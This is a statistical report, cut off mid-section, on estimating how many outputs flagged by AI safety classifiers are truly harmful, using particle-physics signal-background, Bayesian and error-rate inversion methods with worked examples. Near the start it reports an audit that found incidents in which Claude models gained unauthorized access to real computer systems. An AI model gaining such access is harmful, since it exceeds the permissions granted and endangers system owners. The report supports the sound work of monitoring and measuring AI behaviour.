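# Estimating how many flagged AI outputs are really harmful: Bayesian and frequentist signal-background methods

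## What the flagged count does and does not say

A safety classifier is a program that screens an AI system's outputs and flags the ones it scores as harmful. AI companies rely on classifiers because nobody can read millions of outputs. Classifiers miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. If a classifier flagged 1,000 outputs last week, the count alone doesn't show whether 900 of them were harmful or 80.

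The *harmful fraction* is the share of a flagged set that is harmful. An analyst can estimate it by working backwards from the classifier's known error rates, by combining the flagged count with an earlier estimate, or by having people label a sample of the flagged outputs.

Flagged outputs can far outnumber harmful ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic had made the first scan deliberately broad. It looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which many harmless transcripts contain.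 The 9.2 million flags count transcripts with those signs and would greatly overestimate how often a model gains unauthorized access.

This problem is familiar in particle physics. A collider produces a few events of the kind under study (the *signal*) among a great many others (the *background*), and the test that selects signal events also selects some background events. *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* (Frühwirth and Mitaroff, 2023) sets out the statistics of such a test. Its results also apply to safety classifiers, with harmful outputs as the signal and harmless outputs as the background.

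### The two-by-two table

Every output is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or does not, which gives four combinations. Example A below takes its numbers from an example in Frühwirth and Mitaroff, with outputs in place of their events.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

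Two rates describe the classifier, each calculated from one column of the table. The *sensitivity*, ε, is the probability that the classifier flags a harmful output, here 90 out of 100, or 0.9. The *false-positive rate*, β, is the probability that it flags a harmless one, here 50 out of 1,000, or 0.05. (Many papers instead give the *specificity*, 1 − β, which is 0.95 here.) The difference ε − β is the classifier's *discrimination*, J, which is 0.85 here. If J were zero, the classifier would flag harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, so a flag would give no information about whether an output was harmful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which studies language models as graders of other models' answers, calls J by its older name, Youden's J, and warns that corrections for a grader's errors become unstable when J is small.

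The other shares also depend on the traffic. *Prevalence*, θ, is the harmful share of all N outputs, here 100 out of 1,100, or 9.1%. The *flagged share*, q, is the probability that an output gets a flag, here 140 out of 1,100, or 12.7%. The harmful fraction, φ, is the harmful share of the flagged outputs in the top row, here 90 out of 140, or 64%. Physicists call φ purity, and machine-learning researchers call it precision.

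In practice the analyst sees only the right-hand column, which shows that the classifier flagged 140 outputs and passed 960. Very different values in the four inner boxes would give the same totals. A flawless classifier would raise 140 flags on a batch with 140 harmful outputs, but a classifier with a false-positive rate of 12.7% would raise about 140 flags on a batch with no harmful outputs.

To fill in the boxes, the analyst needs ε and β from another source. Physicists estimate them by running the test on simulated events whose true type they know. For a safety classifier, the analyst can use a *calibration set*, a collection of outputs with known labels. Frühwirth and Mitaroff treat the resulting error rates as known constants, reasoning that a large enough simulation can estimate them to any desired precision. They add that a simulation that misrepresents reality will bias the rates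 in ways that are hard to detect.

Statisticians call rejecting a true null hypothesis a type I error and failing to reject a false one a type II error. Frühwirth and Mitaroff take "this event is signal" as their null hypothesis, so their type I error is a missed signal event. Cowan and Lista (2025), in *Statistics*, a chapter of the Particle Data Group's standard review of the field, explain that the null hypothesis in a search for something new is usually "background only", which makes the type I error a false positive. The Greek letters swap meanings too, so β is the false-positive rate in Frühwirth and Mitaroff but the probability of a miss in Cowan and Lista. From here on, this report uses "miss" and "false positive", and β always means the false-positive rate.

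### Bayes' theorem for a flagged output

The easiest mistake to make with the table is to confuse ε with φ. The sensitivity, ε, is the fraction of harmful outputs that are flagged, while the harmful fraction, φ, is the fraction of flagged outputs that are harmful. A classifier can therefore flag 90% of harmful outputs without 90% of its flags being correct. Bayes' theorem connects the two quantities, and the derivation is short.

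Pick an output at random. It is harmful with probability θ, and if it is harmful the classifier flags it with probability ε. So the probability that it is both harmful and flagged is εθ. It is harmless with probability 1 − θ, and the classifier then flags it with probability β, which gives β(1 − θ) for harmless and flagged. Those are the only two ways to get a flag, so

q = εθ + β(1 − θ).

The harmful fraction is the part of q that comes from harmful outputs:

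φ = εθ / q.

In example A, εθ is 0.9 × 1/11, or 0.0818, and q is 0.1273, so εθ/q is 0.643. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same equation for q for language models used as graders.

The theorem is easier to picture in odds, meaning the number of harmful outputs per harmless one. Example A has 1 harmful output for every 10 harmless ones. The classifier flags harmful outputs at 18 times the rate of harmless ones (0.9/0.05), so the flagged outputs include 18 harmful for every 10 harmless, matching the 90 and 50 in the table. As Frühwirth and Mitaroff point out, the harmful share of flagged outputs depends only on the prevalence and the ratio ε/β.

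### Rarer harm, and less traffic

One harmful output in eleven would be an alarming rate for a deployed system. Example B is closer to what an operator might hope to see. It has 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier with the same sensitivity as before but a lower false-positive rate of 1%. Example C has the same classifier and prevalence as Example B, but a tenth as many outputs. The table gives expected counts, rounded to the nearest whole number.

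| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs screened (N) | 1,100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful outputs | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Prevalence (θ) | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity (ε) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate (β) | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless and flagged | 50 | 999 | 100 |
| Flagged set (F) | 140 | 1,089 | 109 |
| Harmful fraction (φ) | 64.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

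The classifier in B is five times as good as the one in A by the ratio ε/β (90 against 18). But a much smaller share of the outputs it flags are harmful, because only one output in 1,000 is harmful in B. For half of its flagged outputs to be harmful, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%.

If B contained no harmful outputs, its flagged count would be 1,000. A hundred harmful outputs raise it to 1,089, so nearly the whole count measures β. In C, harmful outputs raise the count from 100 to 109, but chance alone moves it by about 10 from batch to batch. An analyst looking at C's flagged count could easily fail to notice that C contained any harmful outputs.

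The same arithmetic applies to a small real audit. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to flag conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, that touched on suicide or self-injury. Clinicians then read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found 6 such cases. The model had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594. Its specificity was therefore 99.2%, but only 6 of its 11 flags (54.5%) were right. With the same error rates and a tenth of the prevalence, about 11% of the flags would be right. The flags concern risk in the conversation rather than harmful outputs, and four of the paper's six authors work for the company behind Ash.

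A classifier's precision depends on the material it screens. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which sorts reports of AI incidents into the categories of a well-known list of security risks, put a single classifier's precision at 93% in two categories and 13% in another. Differences in prevalence may not explain all of that spread, because the classifier's error rates may also differ between categories.

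### Rates, counts and the luck of one batch

People often confuse two pairs of quantities. The first is prevalence and the number of harmful outputs in a batch. Prevalence is a long-run rate that describes the traffic. The number in a batch varies even when the traffic stays the same, just as ten tosses of a fair coin do not always give five heads. Frühwirth and Mitaroff use a single symbol for both, first for the signal share of the data set at hand and later for a fixed, unknown rate behind many possible data sets.

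The *binomial distribution* gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries with the same chance of success. If each of A's 1,100 outputs has a 1-in-11 chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful outputs is 100, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 9.5. The *Poisson distribution* gives the probability of each possible count when the number of tries is not fixed, as with the harmful outputs that arrive in a day. Its standard deviation is the square root of its average, so an average of 100 gives a standard deviation of 10. Physicists often treat signal and background as two independent Poisson counts, because the number of events a collider produces is not fixed in advance.

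The other pair is the long-run and the realised harmful fraction. The *long-run fraction* is φ, the value to expect over many flagged sets produced in the same way. The *realised fraction* is the harmful share of this particular flagged set. Frühwirth and Mitaroff define purity as an expected share and then let the actual number of signal events in the selected sample follow a binomial distribution around it. For a flagged set of size F, the probability that exactly k outputs are harmful is

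P(k) = [F! / (k! (F − k)!)] × φ^k × (1 − φ)^(F − k).

With φ at 64.3%, about 19 in 20 sets of 140 flags like A's will contain between 79 and 101 harmful outputs, a realised fraction of 56% to 72%. B and C have the same φ, but the range is about 6.6% to 9.9% for B and 3.7% to 12.8% for C (4 to 14 harmful outputs among 109). Knowing θ, ε and β exactly would not narrow these ranges.

The formula assumes that the number of harmful outputs in the batch is free to vary. If someone knew that exactly 100 of A's 1,100 outputs were harmful, the standard deviation of the number of harmful outputs among the 140 flagged would fall from 5.7 to under 3.

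A manager deciding how many reviewers to hire for next year needs the long-run fraction, while an investigator reporting how many of last month's flagged outputs were harmful needs the realised fraction. The investigator could find it exactly by reading all of those outputs, but the long-run fraction would still be somewhat uncertain because last month is only one sample. The Ash audit's 6 correct flags out of 11 are a realised fraction, and with so few flags they give only a rough estimate of the long-run one.

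### Priors, posteriors and the two kinds of interval

Statisticians disagree about what a probability is, and their methods differ as a result. In the frequentist view, as Cowan and Lista put it, a probability is the limiting frequency of an outcome in a repeatable experiment. An unknown rate such as θ is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to speak of the probability that it lies below 1%. In the Bayesian view, a probability can express a degree of belief, so we can assign a probability to θ lying below 1%.

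A *prior* is the probability assigned before seeing the data, and a *posterior* is the probability after seeing them. In Example A, the prior probability that an output is harmful is 9.1%, and the posterior probability once the classifier has flagged it is 64.3%. Frequentists accept this calculation because the outputs really do come in large numbers and 9.1% is a frequency, but they object to putting a prior on θ or φ itself.

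Such a prior is a curve over the possible values. For a share between 0 and 1, the usual choice is the *Beta distribution*, Beta(a, b). Its average is a/(a + b), and it narrows as a and b increase. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it treats all shares alike. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* uses this flat prior for the classifier's precision on one group of incidents whose labels nobody had checked. For an average count, which can be any positive number, the usual choice is the *gamma distribution*, which has average a/b when its shape is a and its rate is b. Both are *conjugate priors*, meaning that binomial data turn a Beta prior into another Beta and Poisson data turn a gamma prior into another gamma, so updating requires only addition.

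A 95% *credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, so given the prior and the model, the unknown value lies inside it with probability 95%. People often read a 95% *confidence interval* the same way, which *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists among the most common misinterpretations. The 95% describes the procedure. If researchers repeated the experiment endlessly and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* points out that the theory does not give a 95% probability that the one interval in hand contains the true value, because that interval either contains it or does not.

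Cowan and Lista note that in many problems the two approaches give similar numbers, though they answer different questions. The agreement is weakest when data are scarce. The Ash audit had only six true cases for measuring sensitivity, and the model flagged all six. Stamatis and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 54.1% to 100%. With a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the Bayesian posterior is Beta(7, 1), which gives a 95% credible interval of 59.0% to 99.6%.

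## The frequentist estimate from known error rates

An analyst can use *error-rate inversion* to estimate the harmful fraction from a classifier's known sensitivity and false-positive rate, the number of outputs screened (N), and the number of flags (F). The analyst calculates how many of the N outputs would have to be harmful for the classifier to raise F flags on average. This doesn't require reading any flagged outputs or stating a prior belief about how common harm is.

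### Two equations and two unknowns

Write H for the number of harmful outputs in the batch and G for the number of harmless ones. Frühwirth and Mitaroff write one equation for the outputs that the test selects and one for the outputs that it rejects:

εH + βG = F

(1 − ε)H + (1 − β)G = N − F

Adding the two gives H + G = N. Putting G = N − H into the first equation gives (ε − β)H + βN = F, and so

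H = (F − βN)/J and G = (εN − F)/J.

The term βN is the number of flags that the classifier would raise, on average, if every output were harmless. Swapping one harmless output for a harmful one adds J flags on average, so dividing the excess flags by J gives the number of harmful outputs. The classifier flags a share ε of those, and dividing by F gives the harmful fraction:

φ = εH/F = (ε/J)(1 − βN/F).

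In Example A, βN is 0.05 × 1,100, or 55. The 140 flags exceed that by 85, and 85/0.85 gives 100 harmful outputs. The classifier should have flagged 90 of them, so φ is 90/140, or 64.3%. In Example B, βN is 1,000, the excess is 89, and 89/0.89 again gives 100 harmful outputs. The classifier should have flagged 90 of them, so φ is 90/1,089, or 8.3%.

Analysts often skip the subtraction and estimate H as F/ε. Frühwirth and Mitaroff accept this shortcut only when the false-positive rate is negligible. The rate has to be small compared with the prevalence. In B the rate is 1%, which is ten times the prevalence, so the shortcut gives 1,210 harmful outputs instead of 100.

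Doctors face the same problem with blood tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Using a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, they estimate a prevalence of 2.4%. The formula for φ suggests that about 43% of the positive results were correct, or roughly 5 of the 12.

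The strongest argument for the method is that its estimate of H is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero. Over many batches with the same H and G, the flagged count averages εH + βG, and substituting that average for F in (F − βN)/J gives exactly H. When Frühwirth and Mitaroff simulated 100,000 data sets like A, the estimated harmful counts averaged 99.94, against a true average of 100. A Bayesian calculation with Haldane's prior gives the same counts. The estimate of φ is slightly biased, because F also appears in its denominator. On average it is too low by about 0.3 percentage points in A and 0.1 in B, which is small compared with the random error in each.

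A second advantage is that the calibration set and live traffic can differ in prevalence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. In their simulation, half of the test answers were correct, while the share of correct answers in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Error-rate inversion was the only one of the five methods compared that stayed unbiased throughout. An operator can therefore calibrate on a set with many harmful outputs and apply the result to traffic where harm is rare, provided ε and β are the same in both.

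### The same formula in several fields

Epidemiologists call the formula for prevalence, H/N, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, but *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the formula back at least to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck.

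In machine learning, this estimate is called the *adjusted count*. It is used for *quantification*, which is estimating how many items in a set belong to a class without necessarily classifying each item correctly. According to *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016), the name "quantification" comes from George Forman, whose employer, HP, wanted to track how common different customer-support problems were. In *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (2005), Forman solved the same two equations and tested the result on 21 text-classification tasks. In one experiment, 20% of the items in each test set were positive. With only 10 positive training examples, both the raw and adjusted counts were too low. With more positive examples, the adjusted count converged on 20%, but the raw count never did.

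Particle physicists use versions of this estimate. *Application of Bayesian probability theory to the measurement of binomial data* (Kelly, 1999) calls this the "measurement problem" and solves it by inverting a two-by-two matrix of error rates. *Reformulation of a likelihood approach to fake-lepton estimation* (Erdmann, Grunwald and colleagues, 2021) describes the "matrix method", which physicists use to count objects that a detector mistakes for electrons or muons. Its formula gives the amount of background left in the selected sample, which here is the number of harmless outputs in the flagged set. In the notation used here, that number is (β/J)(εN − F), or 50 in Example A.

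AI researchers now apply the formula to model outputs. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) measured how often 17 language models gave authoritarian responses. Other language models judged the open-ended responses. A judge with many false positives would make every model look more authoritarian than it is, so the researchers used the adjusted count to correct the judged rates.

### Three ways to imagine a repeat

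A frequentist standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment. An analyst with one week of logs has to imagine the repeats. Frühwirth and Mitaroff call the imagined collection of data sets the *parent population* and work through three choices of parent population.

Suppose first that every repeat has exactly N outputs, as when an auditor always draws 1,100 from the logs. The flagged count is then binomial, with standard deviation √(Nq(1 − q)), or 11.05 in A. Dividing by J gives a standard deviation of 13.0 for the estimated harmful count. The estimated harmful and harmless counts always add up to 1,100, so an error of +5 in one means an error of −5 in the other. They therefore have the same standard deviation and a correlation of −1.

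Now suppose each repeat covers one week and outputs arrive at a steady average rate of 1,100 a week. N is then a Poisson count with a standard deviation of about 33. Ten in eleven outputs are harmless, so most of the added variation falls on the harmless estimate. Its standard deviation rises to 32.84, while that of the harmful estimate rises only to 13.35. An unusually busy week tends to raise both estimates, which offsets most of their negative correlation and leaves it at −0.18.

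The third choice lets the average rate change from week to week, so N comes from a mixture of Poisson distributions. If the weekly rate has variance τ², the variance of the estimated harmful count grows by θ²τ² and that of the harmless count by (1 − θ)²τ². Frühwirth and Mitaroff give formulas for the case where the rate is itself a Poisson count. With A's numbers, they give standard deviations of 13.7 and 44.6 and a correlation of +0.02.

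Real traffic may vary much more than that. If the weekly rate had a standard deviation of 20% of its average, the two standard deviations would be about 24 and 203, and the correlation would be +0.80. The table gives the results for Example A.

| | N fixed | N Poisson | Mixture, Poisson rate | Mixture, rate varies by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of harmful count | 13.00 | 13.35 | 13.7 | 24 |
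| Standard deviation of harmless count | 13.00 | 32.84 | 44.6 | 203 |
| Correlation | −1 | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.80 |

The same data and estimate can therefore have quite different standard errors, depending on which repeats the analyst has in mind. Frühwirth and Mitaroff concede that the choice of parent population can lead analysts to different conclusions. Frequentists often criticize Bayesian answers for depending on the choice of prior in a similar way.

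The disagreement disappears if we take N as given. Among repeats with exactly 1,100 outputs, all three populations give standard deviations of 13.0 and a correlation of −1. Frühwirth and Mitaroff consider these conditional figures much more meaningful when there is only one data set. That seems right for a safety team, which knows how many outputs it screened last week. The wider figures matter when forecasting next month's number of harmful outputs, because the amount of traffic is not yet known.

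### The standard error of the harmful fraction

The choice of parent population hardly matters for φ. The formula depends on F and N only through the ratio N/F, and a busy week raises both in proportion. When the counts are large, all three populations give the same standard error.

To find it, multiply the standard deviation of F by the amount that φ changes when F changes by one. This is *linear error propagation*, which treats the curve relating φ to F as a straight line near the observed value. The slope of φ = (ε/J)(1 − βN/F) is (ε/J)(βN/F²), and the estimated standard deviation of F is √(F(1 − F/N)). Their product is

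SE(φ) = (ε/J)(βN/F) × √((1 − F/N)/F).

The second factor is the relative uncertainty in the flagged count. The first factor converts that into uncertainty about φ, and is large when false positives make up most of the flags.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated φ | 64.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| First factor | 0.416 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Second factor | 0.079 | 0.030 | 0.095 |
| Standard error of φ | 3.3 points | 2.8 points | 8.9 points |

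A and B have nearly the same standard error for different reasons. B has almost eight times as many flags as A, so its flagged count is relatively more precise. But βN accounts for 1,000 of B's 1,089 flags, so a small percentage change in the total causes a large percentage change in the remainder. Raising or lowering F by one standard deviation, about 33 flags, would change the estimate of φ to 11.0% or 5.4%. An error of 3 points is about a twentieth of φ in A and a third of φ in B.

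In C, which has a tenth of B's traffic, the standard error is larger than the estimate. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the traffic, so an operator with B's classifier and prevalence would need to screen about 780,000 outputs to reduce it to one point.

Erdmann and colleagues warn that linear propagation can give misleading intervals because the true relationship is curved. The analyst can avoid this by finding a confidence interval for the flagged share q and converting each end into a value of φ. The choice of method makes little difference at these sample sizes. For A, converting the ends gives a 95% interval of 56.7% to 69.9%, compared with 57.8% to 70.7% from linear propagation. For B, it gives 2.4% to 13.4%, compared with 2.8% to 13.7%.

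Chance flags change the estimate more when the classifier is poor. Each one changes the estimate of H by 1/J. In A and B, 1/J is barely more than 1. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one model's J was only about 0.09 when it graded another model's biology answers. At that J, each chance flag would move the estimated count by more than ten. The paper also cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the uncorrected one.

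Kelly measures this instability with the *condition number* of the error-rate matrix, which is an upper bound on how much the inversion can magnify relative errors in the inputs. Its best possible value is 1, and it grows without limit as ε and β approach each other. It is about 1.2 in both A and B, even though B is harder, because it compares the error with the size of the whole solution, harmful and harmless counts together. An error of 37 outputs (the standard deviation of B's estimated harmful count) is trivial compared with 99,900 harmless outputs but serious compared with 100 harmful ones. A good condition number therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate when harm is rare.

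### The fraction in one particular flagged set

The standard errors above are for the long-run fraction. An investigator who wants the realised fraction must also allow for chance variation in the batch, which has a standard deviation of 4.0 points in A.

The two errors are independent because, with N known, the estimate depends only on F, and for a given F the number of harmful outputs among the flags follows its own binomial distribution. The total error is therefore the square root of the sum of their squares, which in A is √(3.3² + 4.0²), or 5.2 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the realised fraction is 54% to 75%, or 76 to 104 of the 140 flagged outputs.

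In B, chance variation in the batch contributes only 0.8 points, and the total is 2.9. The interval is about 2.5% to 14%, or 28 to 152 harmful outputs among the 1,089 flagged. That may be precise enough to plan reviewers' hours, but it would be very vague in an incident report.

By contrast, the estimate of H, the number of harmful outputs in the whole batch, is closer to the realised number than to the long-run average. In Frühwirth and Mitaroff's results for A with N fixed, the estimate has a standard deviation of 13.0 around its long-run average of 100, but only 8.84 around the batch's actual number. A batch with unusually many harmful outputs tends to get unusually many flags, so the estimate partly follows the actual number (correlation 0.73). The estimate of φ does not follow the realised fraction in this way. Two batches with 140 flags each get the same estimate of φ, even if one contains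 85 harmful flagged outputs and the other 95.

### Impossible answers

The formula can give impossible estimates. If F is less than βN, the estimated number of harmful outputs is negative. If F is more than εN, the estimated number of harmless outputs is negative and φ is above 100%. To avoid both problems, F must be between 55 and 990 in A, and between 1,000 and 90,000 in B. The expected count in B is 1,089, just above the lower limit.

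According to Kelly, if the share of events that pass the test lies outside the range from β to ε, the estimates of β and ε are "almost certainly incorrect". Edwards and colleagues similarly take an impossible prevalence as a sign that the assumed sensitivity and specificity are incompatible with the data. They suggest that the knowledge behind the assumed rates may be flawed, or that the people in the calibration study may differ from those in the main study.

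This reading is sound when the flagged count is far outside the range, but chance alone can push the count slightly outside. With correct error rates, about 3 in 1,000 batches like B would have fewer than 1,000 flags. About 18% of batches like C, where the expected count is 109, would fall below the limit of 100. If a batch contained no harmful outputs, the estimate would be negative about half the time, so negative estimates are common for a very safe system even when the classifier is well calibrated.

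The size of the shortfall separates the two explanations. If no output were harmful, F would average βN with a standard deviation of √(Nβ(1 − β)), which is 31.5 in B. A count of 980 is well within that spread, so it is consistent with correct rates and no harm. A count of 900 is more than three standard deviations low, which would happen in fewer than one batch in 1,000. Kelly's conclusion is then the better one, and the false-positive rate on this traffic is probably nearer 0.9% than 1%. The operator can learn this without labelling any outputs, because if a classifier flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, its false-positive rate cannot exceed the share of outputs it flags in the long run.

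Practice varies on what to report when the corrected estimate is below zero or above the total, N. Forman replaces negative counts with zero and counts above N with N. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also replaces negative estimates with zero. That study used GPT-5.4 to sort pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar. The model's specificity was 96.8%, so any share of "similar" verdicts below 3.2% led to a corrected estimate of zero. Ausvet's online calculator for epidemiologists, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, instead displays "<0" or ">1" and describes such results as inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

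Ausvet's practice is safer, because a plain zero hides the warning. Replacing negative values with zero also biases the method. Suppose an operator screened B's traffic every week for a year and no output was harmful. The raw estimates would average zero, because the negative weeks would cancel the positive ones. If the operator replaced the negative values with zeros, the average would be about 14 harmful outputs a week. An operator who plans to combine weeks should keep the negative values.

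In the extreme case, the classifier raises no flags. The estimate of H is then −βN/J, which is at most zero, and φ is undefined because its denominator is zero. The usual standard error is also misleading because, as Kelly points out, the normal approximation gives a variance of zero when no events pass the test. The analyst therefore gets an estimate of no harm with apparently perfect precision.

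*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a real case in which a language model checking a company's AI agents that carry out transactions flagged nothing in one batch, where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. It estimates the check's sensitivity at roughly 20%, but measured this on patterns of defect rather than single turns of conversation, and warns against mixing the two. If the 20% figure applied to this batch and the defects were independent, the chance of missing all 23 would be only 0.6%. Either the sensitivity on that batch was much lower, or the defects were alike and the check missed them for the same reason.

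## The Bayesian estimate from conjugate priors

When a classifier flags nothing, a Bayesian calculation, unlike the frequentist formula, treats the zero as limited evidence. Suppose the classifier screens 1,100 outputs and flags none, and the analyst starts with a uniform prior on the flagged share, q. The posterior is then Beta(1, 1101), which gives a 95% probability that q is below 0.27%. Knoetig (2014) makes the same point about physics experiments in *Signal discovery, limits, and uncertainties with sparse On/Off measurements*: "measuring zero is different from not measuring at all".

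### The case for a posterior

*Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* (D'Agostini, 1995) uses bets to make probability as a degree of belief concrete. Someone who gives an event probability p should be willing to pay p dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event occurs. D'Agostini notes that most physicists already speak of the probability that a particle's mass lies in some range, even though they believe probability is a limiting frequency.

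Prosper (2018), in *Probability and Statistical Inference*, argues that frequentist methods address the wrong question. They describe which data sets a given model could produce, but a scientist has one data set and wants to know which models are compatible with it. A safety team is in the same position when a manager asks how likely it is that most of last week's flags were correct. The team can get that probability directly from the posterior.

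The prior lets the analyst include earlier knowledge. Using last month's posterior as this month's prior gives the same result as pooling the two months from the start. Small counts need no special treatment. Loparco and Mazziotta (2011), in *A Bayesian approach to evaluate confidence intervals in counting experiments with background*, point out that a common frequentist method needs adjusting when the observed count is zero or below the expected background, whereas their Bayesian formulas hold for every count.

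The Bayesian estimate requires the analyst to choose a prior. In *Objective Bayesian analysis of counting experiments with correlated sources of background*, Casadei, Grunwald and colleagues (2015) see this as a benefit because it forces scientists to be explicit about their assumptions. They still regard both Bayesian and frequentist approaches as legitimate and choose between them according to the question.

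### A prior on the flagged share

Frühwirth and Mitaroff put the prior on q, because the flagged count depends directly on it. If q were known, the probability of F flags among N outputs would be proportional to q^F × (1 − q)^(N − F). A Beta(a, b) prior is proportional to q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1). Multiplying the two gives

q^(F + a − 1) × (1 − q)^(N − F + b − 1),

which is the curve for Beta(F + a, N − F + b). The analyst adds the flags to a and the unflagged outputs to b. The posterior average of q is (F + a)/(N + a + b), so the prior counts for as much as a + b extra outputs, of which a had flags.

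Frühwirth and Mitaroff list three priors for an analyst with no earlier information, and also try one that assumes q is about 15%, plus or minus 5 percentage points. The table shows all four applied to Example A, where the classifier flagged 140 of 1,100 outputs.

| Prior | Beta(a, b) | Posterior for q | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(141, 961) | 100.9 |
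| Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(140.5, 960.5) | 100.4 |
| Haldane | Beta(0, 0) | Beta(140, 960) | 100.0 |
| Informative | Beta(7.5, 42.5) | Beta(147.5, 1002.5) | 101.3 |

Jeffreys's prior comes from a rule that gives equivalent answers whichever scale the analyst uses for the unknown quantity. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, and Haldane's prior puts still more there. Haldane's prior is *improper*, meaning that the area under its curve is infinite, but the posterior is proper as long as the classifier flags at least one output and passes at least one.

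To turn a belief into an informative prior, the analyst needs only an average m and a standard deviation d. The formulas for the average and variance of a Beta distribution give

a + b = m(1 − m)/d² − 1, and a = m(a + b).

For a prior with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, m(1 − m)/d² is 0.1275/0.0025, or 51. Subtracting 1 gives a + b = 50, so a is 7.5 and b is 42.5. A prior this vague counts as much as 50 outputs, compared with 1,100 real ones.

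The recipe can produce a curve that the analyst didn't intend. In *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests*, D'Agostini and Esposito (2020) applied it to the sensitivity of a Covid-19 antibody test, which they expected to be about 95%, give or take 5 points. They got Beta(17.1, 0.9), whose curve rises without limit as the sensitivity approaches 100% because the second parameter is below 1. They didn't believe the test was perfect, so they raised that parameter to 1.1. When flags are rare, the same problem occurs at the other end of the curve. An analyst who expects q to be 1%, give or take 2 points, gets a = 0.24 and a curve that rises without limit as q approaches zero.

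D'Agostini and Esposito recommend using a flat prior routinely, because readers can then apply their own priors to the result. For example, a reader who prefers the informative prior can add 6.5 and 41.5 to the parameters of the uniform-prior posterior, Beta(141, 961), to get Beta(147.5, 1002.5), the same posterior as in the table.

### From the flagged share to the harmful fraction

Solving q = εθ + β(1 − θ) for prevalence gives θ = (q − β)/J. To get the posterior for θ, the analyst shifts the posterior for q down by β and multiplies by 1/J. The mean and the ends of any interval change in the same way, but the standard deviation is only multiplied by 1/J. In Example A with a uniform prior, q has a mean of 12.8% and a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so prevalence has a mean of 9.2% and a standard deviation of 1.2 points. That corresponds to a mean of 100.9 harmful outputs, with a standard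 deviation of 13.0.

The harmful fraction takes one more step. Since φ = εθ/q, substituting for θ gives

φ = (ε/J)(1 − β/q).

This is the earlier formula with q in place of F/N. As q rises, φ always rises, but more and more slowly because q is in the denominator. In Example A, φ would fall by 7.7 points if q fell from 12.8% to 10.8%, but would rise by only 5.6 points if q rose to 14.8%.

Because φ always increases with q, each quantile of the posterior for q converts exactly to the same quantile of the posterior for φ. In Example A, the 95% credible interval for q runs from 10.9% to 14.8%, which converts to an interval of 57.3% to 70.2% for φ. The median of φ, converted in the same way, is 64.4%. The posterior probability that φ is above 60% is 90%.

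The average does not carry over, because low values of q pull φ down further than high values push it up. The analyst needs the average of 1/q, which for a Beta posterior is (N + a + b − 1)/(F + a − 1). The posterior average of φ is therefore

(ε/J) × [1 − β(N + a + b − 1)/(F + a − 1)].

In Example A the correct average of φ is 64.2%, whereas putting the average q into the formula for φ gives 64.5%. With a tenth of the data (14 flags among 110 outputs), the two values are 63.9% and 66.4%.

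So far φ has been the long-run fraction. To estimate the realised fraction, the analyst averages the binomial distribution for the 140 flagged outputs over the posterior for φ. This gives a mean of 90 harmful outputs with a standard deviation of 7.3, or 5.2 percentage points, the same as the frequentist total error.

The curve also affects the prior. Prosper warns that a flat prior for one quantity is usually not flat for another quantity calculated from it. In Example A, φ lies between 0 and 100% only if q lies between 5% and 90%. A flat prior over that range gives a 95% probability that more than half of the flags are correct. With Example B's error rates, the probability is 99%. An analyst who chooses a flat prior on q to be neutral therefore starts with a strong belief that most flags are correct. In Example A, 1,100 outputs are enough to override that belief.

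A Beta prior on q also allows impossible values of φ. With a uniform prior in Example C, about 17% of the posterior for q lies below β, where φ is negative.

### Why a total cannot split itself

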